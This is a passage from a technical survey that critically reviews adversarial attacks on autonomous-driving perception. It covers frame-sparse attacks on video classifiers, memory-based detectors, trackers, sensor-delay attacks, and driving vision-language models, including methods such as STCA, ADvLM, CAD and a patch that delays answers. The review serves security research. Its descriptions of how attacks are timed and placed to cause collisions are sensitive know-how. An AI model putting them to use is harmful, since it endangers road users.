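The paper's headline figure of 99.5% to 100% success with one altered frame comes from I3D, a convolutional network that processes the whole clip at once and has no recurrent state. A single frame can therefore decide a clip's label even without recurrence. Choosing the frame doubled the success rate on I3D but added only one percentage point on the recurrent network, where the search mostly picked early frames anyway. The I3D result is good evidence that some frames matter far more than others, but it provides little evidence about memory.

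The success rate also depends on how much the attacker may change the frame. Mu and colleagues limited visible change in a second test on I3D, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical videos. The attack succeeded on 35% of clips when the score had to stay at 0.98 or above, and on 96% when the minimum was 0.96.

An attacker who cannot see inside the network can still find influential frames. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker sees only the top label and its probability. The method perturbs every frame, then restores one frame at a time and records how probable the wrong label remains. If restoring a frame makes little difference, the method leaves that frame unaltered. Concentrating on the remaining frames, and on the most conspicuous parts of each, cut queries to the classifier by more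 than 28%.

Both searches need the complete clip and many attempts at it. The search by Mu and colleagues took about 16 seconds per clip to find its frame, while the clip lasts less than two seconds at their figure of 0.047 seconds a frame. During a drive, the attacker would have to decide whether to alter a frame before the later frames exist.

A classifier also gives one final answer for all 40 frames, whereas a driving system produces a new output many times a second, so a wrong output may last only 50 milliseconds before a correct one replaces it. An attack on a classifier counts as a success no matter which frame it alters or which wrong label results, but an attack on a car has to cause a particular kind of error at a moment when it matters. The success rates in these studies therefore don't measure the chance of a crash. They could even understate the risk in some cases, because a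 brief error that doesn't change a clip's label might still be enough to delay braking.

### Detectors with a bird's-eye-view memory

Detectors are closer to driving, since they output a new list of objects at every frame. Those that work from camera images can fail after very small changes to the images. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested BEVFormer, a camera-only detector that carries its bird's-eye-view grid from one frame to the next. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the right objects without false detections, fell from 37.0 to 6.3 when the attack changed each colour value by at most 1 out of 255. The researchers did not limit the attack to a few frames.

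Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, compared an attack on every frame with an attack on one. They ran BEVFormer on recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, and measured how far the attacks moved its bird's-eye-view features from those for the clean recording.

| Attack | Frame 1 | Frame 3 | Frame 5 | Frame 7 | Frame 9 | Frame 11 |
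|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame altered | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Only frame 11 altered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

At frame 11, the error was 0.22 after ten altered frames and about a quarter lower, at 0.16, after ten clean ones. In these figures, the error stops accumulating by the third frame and then fluctuates between 0.22 and 0.28, although Xie and colleagues describe errors as accumulating under continuous attack.

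The simple recurrent model predicts that the error will level off like this when *a* is below 1. If each altered frame adds a new error *b*, the total settles at *b* / (1 − *a*). With *b* between 0.11 and 0.16 and a total of about 0.25, *a* would be roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and an error would halve in about one frame. This is a rough estimate because the network isn't linear and the attack recalculates its perturbation for every frame. Measuring the decay directly would require altering one frame and tracking the error through the clean frames that follow. Xie and colleagues altered only the last frame of the sequence, so their test shows how well clean earlier frames protect a detector but can't show how long the damage lasts.

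They also compared detectors with and without memory on the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. For BEVFormer they attacked every frame. For BEVDepth and BEVDet, whose versions with memory also use the features of one recent frame, they attacked only the current frame. The scores under attack are averages over several kinds and strengths of attack.

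| Detector | Earlier frames during the attack | Clean score without → with memory | Attacked score without → with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth | clean | 0.4057 → 0.4844 | 0.1493 → 0.2144 |
| BEVDet | clean | 0.3770 → 0.4570 | 0.1069 → 0.1586 |
| BEVFormer, base version | attacked | 0.4128 → 0.5176 | 0.1585 → 0.1445 |
| BEVFormer, small version | attacked | 0.2623 → 0.4786 | 0.1315 → 0.1593 |

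Both detectors that had clean history benefited from it. Under attack, BEVDepth kept 37% of its clean score without memory and 44% with it, while BEVDet kept 28% without memory and 35% with it. These shares are approximate because the clean scores come from the full validation set and the attacked scores from a small subset.

The evidence that attacked history adds to the damage is less consistent. Xie and colleagues cite the base version of BEVFormer, whose attacked score was lower with memory than without. But the small version's attacked score was higher with memory, even though the attack covered every frame. Memory lowered the share of the clean score that survived the attack in both versions, from 38% to 28% for the base version and from 50% to 33% for the small one. So the conclusion depends partly on whether a tester cares about the final score or the share that survives.

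The four comparisons also don't isolate what the contents of a detector's memory do during an attack. A detector with memory is a different network from one without it, is trained separately, and performs better on clean images. Isolating the effect requires keeping the network and the current image the same and changing only the history.

### One altered image with two different histories

*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inserted a computer-generated traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and altered its colours so that detectors would miss it. The cone stands at a fixed place on the road, and the software redraws it in each frame to match the car's position. The cone stays in view as the car approaches, so it alters the detector's past inputs as well as its current one.

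Cui and colleagues placed the cone in each of the 150 scenes of the nuScenes validation set. It stood 6.5 metres ahead of the car, in the centre or 25 centimetres to the left or right, which gave 450 placements. They kept the 181 placements, from 86 scenes, in which BEVFormer and two other detectors all found the cone in its ordinary colours. BEVFormer's memory started empty for each placement and then received every earlier frame of the scene, between 17 and 22 frames. nuScenes has two labelled frames a second, so these frames cover about 8 to 11 seconds of driving.

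The target score is the detector's highest confidence in a traffic cone within a metre of the cone's true position, or zero if it finds none there. The attack counts as a success if the score is below 0.3. When every frame showed the ordinary cone, the average score was 0.793. Cui and colleagues then gave BEVFormer the same current image, which showed the altered cone, after earlier frames that showed either the ordinary cone or the altered one.

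They did this for two versions of the altered cone. They calculated the colours of one by tracing the effect of earlier images on the current detection through every update of the memory, and the colours of the other by treating the contents of the memory as fixed.

| Calculation of the colours | Ordinary cone in earlier frames | Altered cone in earlier frames |
|---|---|---|
| Traces effects through the memory | score 0.239, 129 of 181 succeed (71.3%) | score 0.103, 155 of 181 succeed (85.6%) |
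| Treats the memory as fixed | score 0.229, 132 of 181 succeed (72.9%) | score 0.125, 152 of 181 succeed (84.0%) |

Altering the current image caused most of the fall in score. For the version that traces effects through the memory, it lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.239. Replacing the ordinary history with the altered one lowered the score by another 0.136, about a fifth of the total fall, and accounted for 26 of the 155 successes. For the other version, the altered history accounted for about a sixth of the fall and 20 of the 152 successes.

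This effect is still substantial, since the altered history more than halved the remaining score. It also agrees with the result for BEVDepth and BEVDet. When the earlier frames show an ordinary cone, the memory holds evidence of the cone that partly makes up for the misleading image.

Tracing effects through the memory helped the attacker much less. It lowered the score by 0.022 when the history was also altered and raised it by 0.010 when the history was clean. Cui and colleagues repeatedly resampled the scenes to estimate uncertainty, and the resulting intervals exclude zero for both score differences but not for the differences in the number of successes. They give no interval for the comparison between histories, where the score difference is about six times as large.

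To check whether any repainting would have had the same effect, they also gave the cone random colours that changed the image about as much. With these colours, BEVFormer scored 0.823, slightly above its score for the ordinary cone.

AdvMTO tests most directly what memory contributes during an attack, but the attack it tests is persistent, with the cone altered in every earlier frame in which it was visible. Altering only three frames would probably add less than altering the whole history did, at least with the same cone. An attacker who could change whole images might gain more from the memory, because the cone is small and distant in most of the earlier frames. In a separate test of a cone designed to work from several angles, BEVFormer's score was 0.07 at 6.5 metres and 0.60 at 10 metres, which suggests that the altered colours had little effect in frames recorded from further away.

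The comparison also leaves out the reverse case, in which a clean current image follows an altered history. That case would directly measure carry-over in the model. The published figures instead measure how much an altered history strengthens an ongoing attack.

Cui and colleagues found that leaving earlier lidar scans out of a test can make an attack look much weaker than it is. They tested BEVFusion, which combines camera images with the current lidar scan and nine earlier ones, on a cone with altered colours and a slightly altered shape. When they simulated the cone correctly in all ten scans, the attack lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.180. When they put the cone only in the current scan, the score fell from 0.327 to 0.191. The final scores are almost the same, but the second fall is about half as large because BEVFusion was less sure of the ordinary cone without the earlier scans.

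### How many frames it takes to hijack a track

A tracker's memory is an explicit list of tracks, so an attack's lasting effects are easier to see. Tracker hijacking uses a false box to pull a car's track off course. Jia and colleagues count it as successful if the car's correct detection matches no existing track once the attack stops. They tested this on 20 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of road videos recorded at 30 frames a second. In ten clips the aim was to make a parked car appear to move into the road, and in the other ten to make a car ahead appear to move out of the way.

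The attack alters a small area on the back of the car, one video frame at a time, and stops as soon as the car's correct detection no longer matches its track. In the first altered frame, the attacker creates a false box that gives the track a false speed, so in later frames the attacker only has to hide the real car.

The attack took two to three altered frames on average. Its success rate was close to 100% with three altered frames and either 50% or 30% with one, depending on the tracker's measurement noise setting.

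For comparison, Jia and colleagues ran an earlier attack that only hides the car. It succeeded in up to about 25% of cases before the tracker's time limit for lost objects ran out. In those cases, the camera car changed direction while the other car was hidden, so the track's prediction was wrong when the car reappeared. Such an attack needs to work for 60 frames in a row, which Jia and colleagues translate into a success rate of more than 98% per frame. That rate may be too low, because if success in each frame were independent, an attack with a rate of 98.3% would manage 60 frames in a row only 36% of the time.

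Hijacking requires an attacker to fool far fewer frames in a row. In an earlier road test that Jia and colleagues cite, printed patches fooled a detector 72% of the time at 30 kilometres an hour. If each frame had that chance independently, three successes in a row would happen 37% of the time and 60 in a row almost never. This comparison favours hijacking, because those patches only had to mislead a detector, not produce a false box in a chosen place.

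Making a parked car appear to move in took fewer frames than making a moving car appear to move out. A parked car seems to recede as the camera car drives past, so a false movement towards the middle of the road differs more from its existing track. The tracker is then less likely to match the correct detection to the car's track.

Jia and colleagues also tried stricter settings, which they note real systems often use. The tracker then deleted a track after 5 frames without a match instead of 60, and listed a new object after 2 detections instead of 6. Hijacking still took two to three frames, but at 30 frames a second, the false track would last 0.17 seconds instead of two, and the real car would be missing for 0.07 seconds instead of 0.2. However, with these settings a plain hiding attack needs to work for only five frames, and the tracker also drops real cars sooner when the detector misses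 them by accident.

The evidence is narrow. Jia and colleagues picked the 20 clips by hand from 100 random ones, to suit the two scenarios. Even if the attack succeeded on all 20, the true rate for similar clips could be as low as 86% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval). They tested one detector, YOLOv3, and one tracker, which matches boxes only by overlap. They expect the method to work on trackers that also compare objects' appearance, but did not test any. Such a tracker might reject a false box if the image inside it doesn't look like the car. They altered the video files digitally, and no vehicle acted on the results, so the emergency stops and rear-end crashes in the paper are hypothetical.

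### When one sensor lags behind another

Many vehicles combine cameras with lidar, and the software has to match images with lidar scans from the same instant. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, describes an attack called DejaVu that breaks this match by delaying the data from one sensor while making the timestamps appear current. The data are genuine, as in Xiong and Chang's replay of old inputs. Shahriar and colleagues tested fixed and random delays but did not train an attacker to choose the timing.

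They tested two detectors, MVXNet and BEVFusion, and a tracker, MMF-JDT, with delays of up to five frames. MVXNet and MMF-JDT ran on recordings from KITTI, a German dataset with ten frames a second, and BEVFusion ran on nuScenes. The table gives the models' scores with a one-frame delay. Detection scores are average precision, and the tracking score falls with missed objects, false tracks and confused identities.

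| System | No delay | Camera late | Lidar late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| BEVFusion, all objects | 68.4 | 57.6 | 48.6 | 24.8 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking of cars | 82.1 | 72.4 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

MVXNet's score could fall from 84.1 to 9.7 without the detector missing nine cars in ten, because the score also drops when a car is detected in slightly the wrong place. At 15 metres a second, a car travels 1.5 metres in the 0.1 seconds between KITTI frames, so a scan that is one frame late shows a parked car ahead 1.5 metres further away than it is. If the parked car is 4 metres long, the detected box and the true box share only 45% of the length they cover together. A score that requires close overlap will count this as one missed car and one false detection. An error of 1.5 metres could still matter to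 a planner, but much less than a missing car.

BEVFusion scored 30.5 for cars both when the lidar was one frame late and when it was five frames late. This is hard to explain, because an older scan should put moving cars further from their true positions and lower the score again. The BEVFusion figures warrant some caution until someone explains the result.

The tracker depended more on the camera. With the camera three frames late, its score fell from 82.1 to 22.1, and it confused the identities of cars 78 times instead of 10. But with camera and lidar both five frames late, the score was still 80.9, even though a car moving at 15 metres a second travels 7.5 metres in that half second. The score evidently depends on agreement between the sensors and hardly changes when both are equally late. When both delays varied randomly between zero and five frames, the score fell to 32.4, because the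 frames no longer arrived in a consistent order.

The one-frame delay in these tests applied to the whole recording, not just to one frame. Shahriar and colleagues treat the detectors as handling each moment separately, so the detection results give an idea of what one late scan could do to one output. The tracker carries information from frame to frame, but the delay never ended, so the test could not show how quickly tracking recovers.

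Shahriar and colleagues also ran the attack in a closed loop, on the open-source driving software Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo. The attack repeatedly replaced current lidar data with old data. In one drive the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. Late data also disturbed the software's estimate of the car's position, and in one case the car drove into a kerb. These are single demonstrations without a collision rate. The attack has not been tried on a real vehicle, where an attacker would need access to the internal network and would have to deal with its irregular delays.

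## Recorded-video tests of driving models that answer in language

A researcher can compare a detector's list of objects with the real ones, but a video-language model answers questions about a clip in ordinary sentences, so an attacker first has to decide what counts as a wrong answer. A wrong description can do direct harm only if someone or something acts on it, and some driving models convert the same output into a planned path.

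### From a clip to an answer

A 40-second clip at 30 frames a second has 1,200 frames, but Video-LLaVA, a widely used open model, uses only eight of them to answer a question such as whether the car should brake. *Video-LLaVA* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The software samples eight frames at even intervals and shrinks each to 224 × 224 pixels. An encoder divides each frame into 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and computes numerical features for them. A small network converts these features into tokens, which the language model receives with the question. The model then produces its answer one token at a time.

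With this kind of sampling, altering one frame has either no effect or a large one. The eight sampled frames are about 150 frames apart, so a randomly chosen frame has a 0.7% chance of being one of them. If it is, it makes up an eighth of the model's video input. Altering half a second of video (15 consecutive frames) has about a 10% chance of affecting a sampled frame.

Denser sampling is more likely to include an attacked frame, but that frame has less influence on the model. The model in *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) samples one frame a second by default, up to 256 frames. It would take about 40 frames from the same clip, and the half-second burst would include one of them about half the time, but that frame would be only a fortieth of the visual input. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that if the number of sampled frames is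 fixed, the gaps between them grow with the length of the video. Eight frames from a four-second clip are half a second apart, so the same burst would almost always include one.

Models also differ in how they combine the sampled frames. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that groups every two consecutive frames into shared tokens, so an altered frame and its clean neighbour together determine what the language model receives. The model also ties each token's position to clock time. Its successor instead puts a written timestamp before each group of video tokens (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), but the timestamp doesn't reveal whether a frame was altered. The driving model in *Dolphins* (2023) compresses the frames' features and adds learned markers for their order.

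### How STCA chooses and alters frames

STCA, which Bin Jahlan and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to disrupt the connection between neighbouring frames. It works in three stages and needs the whole recording in advance.

In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 and Video-LLaVA each write several captions for the video. CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, then compares the captions with the frames. The attack keeps the three captions with the highest average scores, ranks all frames by how well they match those three, and selects the top 60.

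In the second stage, called the spatial attack, an object detector draws boxes around the objects in the selected frames, and the attacker alters only the pixels inside the boxes. The attacker uses a surrogate, a model they can inspect, to calculate the change that makes its image features match the captions as poorly as possible. They hope the same change will mislead the victim. Each colour value may change by up to 32 out of 255.

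The temporal attack starts from the altered video. It compares the object boxes in each frame with those in the next and treats the areas where they differ as moving regions. Inside these regions, it makes the features of neighbouring frames less similar, and it also pushes the video as a whole further from its captions. The limit on pixel changes in this stage is 16 out of 255. Because the regions depend on movement within the frame, a parked car produces one as the camera drives past, but a car ahead at a constant distance does not, since its box stays in place.

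Bin Jahlan and colleagues tested attacks on 800 videos from BDD100K, the Berkeley Deep Drive collection, and 85 scenes from nuScenes. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Victim | BDD100K, spatial only | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, spatial only | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71% | 57.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

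On BDD100K, the temporal stage roughly doubled the attack's success rate against the two general-purpose models but did not change it against Dolphins, a model trained for driving. On nuScenes, the temporal stage fooled Dolphins on eight more of the 85 scenes.

Careful placement of the changes did not always help. With the same surrogate, PGD, a standard attack that builds up a perturbation in small steps, reached 47.2% on Video-LLaVA, compared with 32.6% for the spatial stage. The two were about equal on Qwen2.5-VL, and the spatial stage did better on Dolphins.

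### Whether STCA is a sparse attack

STCA selects 60 frames per video, but the nuScenes scenes have only about 40, so on that dataset it attacks every frame.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues do not state how many frames each BDD100K video had. BDD100K videos usually last about 40 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is about 1,200 frames. If the victim models had received all of them, 60 altered frames would be 5% of the video, which is sparse. But the eight frames that Video-LLaVA samples would then include an average of 0.4 altered ones, and for at least six videos in ten they would include none. An attack could hardly change the answer for 71% of the videos if the model received no altered frame from most of them. Either the victim models received a much shorter selection of frames, most of them altered, or many answers changed for some other reason.

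The selection method also does little to pick out critical moments. One caption in the paper describes "a journey down a tree-lined street on a clear day". Frames that match such a caption well are typical views of the street, and a pedestrian who steps out for half a second would probably not affect the ranking. Bin Jahlan and colleagues did not compare the selected frames with a random selection of the same size.

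### What counted as a success

Bin Jahlan and colleagues measured the overlap between the answers before and after an attack by dividing the number of distinct words that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. They counted an attack as successful if the overlap was below 0.5.

"The car slows down because the light is red" and "The vehicle brakes for a red traffic light" share three of their 13 distinct words, an overlap of 0.23, which counts as a success. "The traffic light ahead is red" and "The traffic light ahead is green" share five of seven, an overlap of 0.71, which counts as a failure.

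The 0.5 threshold is also harder to reach than it sounds. Two answers with the same number of distinct words must share two-thirds of them, which is a lot for free-form descriptions of a street scene.

In the paper's example for Dolphins, the original answer described the car as moving forward and then stopping, while the answer for the altered video described it only as driving forward. The overlap was 0.27. This looks like a real error, since the reference caption describes a car waiting in traffic. However, the success rate doesn't distinguish such an error from a change of phrasing, and the paper does not report how many of the successes were errors of fact.

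The test also had no control. A model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers about the same clean video, so asking twice about the original would have shown how often the overlap falls below 0.5 without an attack. Adding random noise of the same strength, like the random colours Cui and colleagues gave their traffic cone, would have shown how much of the effect depends on the calculated perturbation.

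Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that training for driving made Dolphins more robust. Dolphins' writing style could produce the same result, because a model with a narrow vocabulary that starts most answers with the same stock phrases will get a high overlap score even when the content changes.

### What the temporal stage adds

The gain from the temporal stage would be hard to interpret even with a perfect measure of success, because this stage changes several things at once. It further perturbs a video that the spatial stage has already altered. If its limit of 16 applies on top of the earlier 32, a colour value could move by up to 48 out of 255. On BDD100K, similarity to the original images (1 = identical) fell from 0.93 after the spatial stage to 0.82 after both. In a separate test on 200 videos, success rose with the permitted perturbation for all three victim models, so some of the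 gain probably came from the larger perturbation alone.

The surrogate also changes, because the temporal stage calculates its perturbation on LanguageBind. Lin, Ye and colleagues built Video-LLaVA on LanguageBind encoders, so the attacker had access to a close relative of the victim's visual encoder. This makes the test less of a black-box test than it appears. The related encoder can't explain all of the increase in attack success, since success also rose sharply on Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers trained its encoder from scratch.

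The researchers did not report results for a version of the last stage with the same surrogate and the same total perturbation but without the term that separates neighbouring frames. They would have needed that version to isolate the effect of time.

It is also uncertain how much the attacked models rely on motion. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) asked six video-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL, simple questions about clean driving videos, such as whether a car was moving forward or backward. It used 200 simulated clips for each type of motion and 60 real clips in total. The answers were unreliable, often favoured one option regardless of the video, and varied with the wording of the prompt. Yet small classifiers trained on the models' internal visual features identified the motion well.

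The models thus often contained information about motion but did not reliably use it in their answers. An attack could destroy this information without changing the answer, or change the answer and leave the information intact. A different description after STCA is therefore weak evidence that the attack broke the model's ability to track changes over time.

### Key frames and closed-loop tests in earlier attacks

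Earlier attacks on driving models that answer in language also involve time, but in other ways. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADvLM, which picks key frames using the model's attention, a map of the image areas that most influence its output. It starts with the first frame and keeps adding the one whose map differs most from the average map of the frames already chosen. For the Dolphins model, which received up to 16 frames, it chose six.

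ADvLM calculates a perturbation from the key frames only, then adds the same perturbation to every frame in the sequence. Dolphins' benchmark score was 42.6 without an attack, 42.3 with four key frames, 39.5 with six and 41.7 with eight. If the attack's strength depended mainly on how much of the scene the key frames covered, the score should change more smoothly, so part of this pattern may be chance.

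The wording of the question had a clearer influence on the attacks' effect. A perturbation calculated with PGD for one wording lowered the score of DriveLM, another driving model, by 14.1 points, but by only 1.7 points when averaged over five wordings of each question. ADvLM calculates its perturbation for several wordings at once, and its effect fell from 17.0 points to 6.6.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked LMDrive, a language-based model that drives in CARLA. They had full access to its weights. The figures are averages of five runs.

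| Measure | No attack | PGD | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined penalty factor (1 = no violations) | 0.787 | 0.608 | 0.599 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.832 | 1.454 | 2.954 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 1.989 | 5.704 | 6.869 |
| Red lights run | 0.654 | 1.321 | 1.473 |
| Driving off the road | 1.437 | 5.203 | 5.188 |

These outcomes are much more meaningful than a change of wording. They show that small perturbations can make a language-based driving model crash more often, at least when the attacker knows the model and alters the images continuously. Zhang and colleagues treated LMDrive as a model that works from single images, so this attack did not involve choosing key frames from a sequence. They also perturbed the live camera images of a real test vehicle that took its commands from Dolphins. The vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs with the attack and in none of ten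 without it.

The same research group then developed CAD, which does not need access to the victim model. CAD, described in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to reason backwards from a wrong driving action to a false description of the road that would justify it. If the wrong action is to drive on, for instance, the description might include a green light. The attack alters the images until CLIP matches them to that description, and it also tries to reverse CLIP's judgement of whether the scene is safe. It does not select which frames to alter.

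CAD lowered LMDrive's driving score in CARLA by 19%, from 49.3 to 40.0, over three runs. The other attacks in the comparison lowered it by about 7% on average. Under CAD, LMDrive's penalty factor fell from 0.86 to 0.77, and the share of the route it completed fell from 59% to 55%, although route completion varied by more than that between runs without an attack.

This could be the most relevant closed-loop result for sparse attacks, because Wang and colleagues ran CAD on the camera images "at a frequency of every 50 frames". This may mean that they altered one frame in 50, or 2% of the video, in which case a 19% fall in the driving score would be a striking effect for so few frames. It could also mean that they recalculated the perturbation every 50 frames and left it in place in between, which would make the attack continuous. They did not run a version that altered every frame, which would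 have settled the matter.

They also tested CAD on two small robot vehicles, with printed patches on a stop sign and on an obstacle. The robots completed 13 of 18 runs without the patches and 2 of 18 with them. A patch stays in view as the robot approaches, so this attack was not brief.

CAD's tests on recorded driving questions cast doubt on whether Dolphins is unusually robust. Wang and colleagues scored the answers for accuracy and quality instead of comparing their wording. Dolphins' score fell by 23%, compared with 19% for the general-purpose model LLaVA and 29% for GPT-4o.

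### Altering every frame to delay the answer

A late answer can also do harm. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) place the same small patch in the corner of every frame to delay a model's answer by making it write far more than it needs to. They calculate the patch with full access to the model and can then add it to new videos without further computation.

The questions in the driving tests called for a yes or no, for example on whether a human should take over. On one set of driving videos, Qwen3-VL normally answered in two tokens and 0.16 seconds. With the patch, it produced 395 tokens on average and took 15.6 seconds. In the paper's other tests with the same model and videos, the averages ranged from 95 to 511 tokens. A strict limit on answer length would prevent most of the delay, but the tests allowed up to 512 tokens.

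Tang and colleagues altered every frame because they expect a model that pools information over time to dilute a change in any single one. Their evidence for this is indirect. Attacks designed for still images had almost no effect on the video models. But in their own tests, a faint perturbation also failed when it was present in every frame, while a visible patch succeeded. The still-image attacks may therefore have failed more because of the type of perturbation than because of dilution over time.

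They also found a stronger effect with eight sampled frames (371 tokens) than with 16 (173 tokens). They suggest that a model relies more on the patch when it has less temporal information. Every frame contained the patch in both cases, so the result doesn't show what altering only one frame in eight would do.

Delays can outlast the attack. Tang and colleagues simulate a system that receives requests at regular intervals and can't start a new one until it has finished the last. The total delay of answer *t* is

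dₜ = gₜ + max(0, dₜ₋₁ − Δt)

where gₜ is the time needed to generate the answer and Δt is the interval between requests. Suppose requests arrive once a second, and one attacked answer takes 15.6 seconds. Each clean answer after that needs only 0.16 seconds, so the system catches up by 0.84 seconds per request, and the next 17 answers still arrive more than a second late. This carry-over is in the queue. It requires neither a memory of the altered frames nor a change in the car's position, and a system that discards outdated requests would avoid it.

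### Questions of order, motion and cause

A better test of an attack on temporal understanding would ask questions with known answers that depend on time. *From Segments to Scenes* (2025) contains 5,861 questions about nuScenes videos, many of them about which event came first, when something happened or how long it lasted. Sreeram and colleagues include questions about the direction of motion and changes of speed. A tester could alter a few of the frames a model samples and count the wrong answers, then repeat the test with those frames blacked out. If the altered frames caused more errors than the blacked-out ones, the attack would have done more than hide what those frames showed.

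As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have attacked a few frames of recorded video shown to a vision-language-action driving model, and none seems to have measured errors about order, motion or cause when only a few frames are attacked. Related work from 2026 measures other outcomes. *STA*, by Xiong and Chang, includes a language-based driving policy but counts collisions. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests language-based systems in the CARLA simulator with patches designed to hide a pedestrian at a crossing or change the steering on a motorway.

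The closest test of how a brief attack affects a model after it ends used a simulated robot arm. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision-language-action model with a patch covering about 5% of the image, then removed the patch at different times and let the model continue with clean images. The model completed 78% of the tasks when they removed the patch as soon as it began to affect the arm's actions, but only 36% when they removed it two seconds later.

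To test whether any disturbance would do the same damage, Wu and colleagues also pushed the arm off course with errors of equal size in random directions. After two seconds of these errors, the model completed 90% of the tasks, or 87% if the errors always pointed the same way. The damage depended on the direction of the attack's errors as well as their size. The model resumed from clean images each time, so it failed tasks because of where the arm and the objects had ended up. The four metres that the turning car covers without braking are a similar change in position.

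## Simulated driving with attacks timed by a learned adversary

Those four metres lead to a crash only if another car is close, so an attacker who can alter just a few frames has to pick the right ones. Trying every possible set of frames would take too many simulated drives, and the best set for one drive may be useless in the next, where the traffic is different.

Attacking at a fixed interval, such as every 11th frame, avoids the search but doesn't account for the traffic. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to decide at each step whether to attack, based on the current situation. They wrote the first rules by hand and later trained software to find its own.

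### Early timing rules

Lin and colleagues attacked agents that play Atari games. An agent is software trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. At each step, the agent's policy π gives every possible action a probability. The rule is to attack when the gap between the most and the least likely action reaches a threshold β:

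max π(s, a) − min π(s, a) ≥ β

In Pong, the agent has little preference between actions while the ball is far away. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, the agent strongly prefers one direction, and moving the other way loses the point. The perturbation then makes the agent take the action it rated lowest. On average over five games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

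The agents received the last four images as a single input. If the perturbation covered that whole input, as it does in the paper's formula, each attacked step altered all four images and the next step started from clean ones, so no perturbation carried over between steps.

Lin and colleagues also tried to lead agents into a chosen situation. They planned a series of wrong actions using a model that predicts future images. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time over fewer than 40 steps, but it required altering the input at every step.

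The preference rule considers only the present step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead predicted the damage an attack would do. They tested this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. At each step, a model predicts where the car will be three steps later, first without an attack and then after each of 200 possible wrong steering commands. The predicted damage is

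D = |T(attacked) − T(unattacked)|

where T is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attack goes ahead only if D exceeds a threshold. One altered step was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control, while the preference rule needed about 80 steps of a 400-step drive for the same effect. When Sun and colleagues checked the predictions in the simulator, 81.5% of them were correct.

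The damage rule mostly picked steps near a corner, where the car was unstable. The preference rule picked steps on a straight, where the agent earned more reward and therefore had a strong preference. A brief error there did little harm, so a strong preference is an unreliable sign of danger.

Predicting damage also has a drawback, because someone has to define damage for each task. Distance from the centre of the road would not work as the measure for the left turn, where the car can stay in its lane and still hit the oncoming car. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained an "antagonist", a second agent that learns both when to attack and which wrong action to cause. They did not test it on driving, but it needed three attacked steps to defeat the Atari agents and between one and five to disrupt simulated robots.

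### An adversary for the left turn

Fan and colleagues extended the antagonist and applied it to the left turn. At each step, their adversary receives the same 26 numbers as the driving agent, the number of attacks it has left, and the acceleration the agent is about to choose. It outputs two numbers. The first ranges from −1 to 1 and triggers an attack if it is zero or higher. The second is a target action, the acceleration or braking that the attack is meant to cause. A separate procedure then calculates a small change to the 26 numbers that should push the agent towards the target action.

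The adversary earns a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues rewarded their antagonist with the negative of the victim's reward, which would be a poor choice here because the adversary might learn to stop the car instead of causing collisions. The driving agent earns up to 1 point per step for speed and loses 1 point for a crash, so stopping the car for one step could reduce its reward by as much as the crash penalty does.

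Fan and colleagues also shortened the training drives by having the simulator start a new drive once the adversary has used its last attack. After that point the adversary's decisions have no effect, so further steps would only dilute the training data. As a side effect, the adversary gets no reward for a crash that happens after its last attack, even if that attack caused it. This may teach the adversary to keep an attack in reserve. In tests with budgets from five to ten attacks, it used only about three per drive.

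They tested the adversary on agents trained with three standard algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) and on FNI-RL, a method designed for safer driving. The table gives the collision rate over 100 drives, with the average number of attacks per drive in brackets. "Every step" is an attack with a learned target action and no budget. "Random target" is an attack with a randomly chosen target action.

| Driving agent | No attack | Learned timing | Every step | Random target |
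|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% (2.5) | 98% (17.4) | 46% (25.8) |
| SAC | 0% | 88% (2.7) | 94% (20.1) | 47% (24.6) |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% (2.0) | 100% (17.4) | 76% (22.2) |
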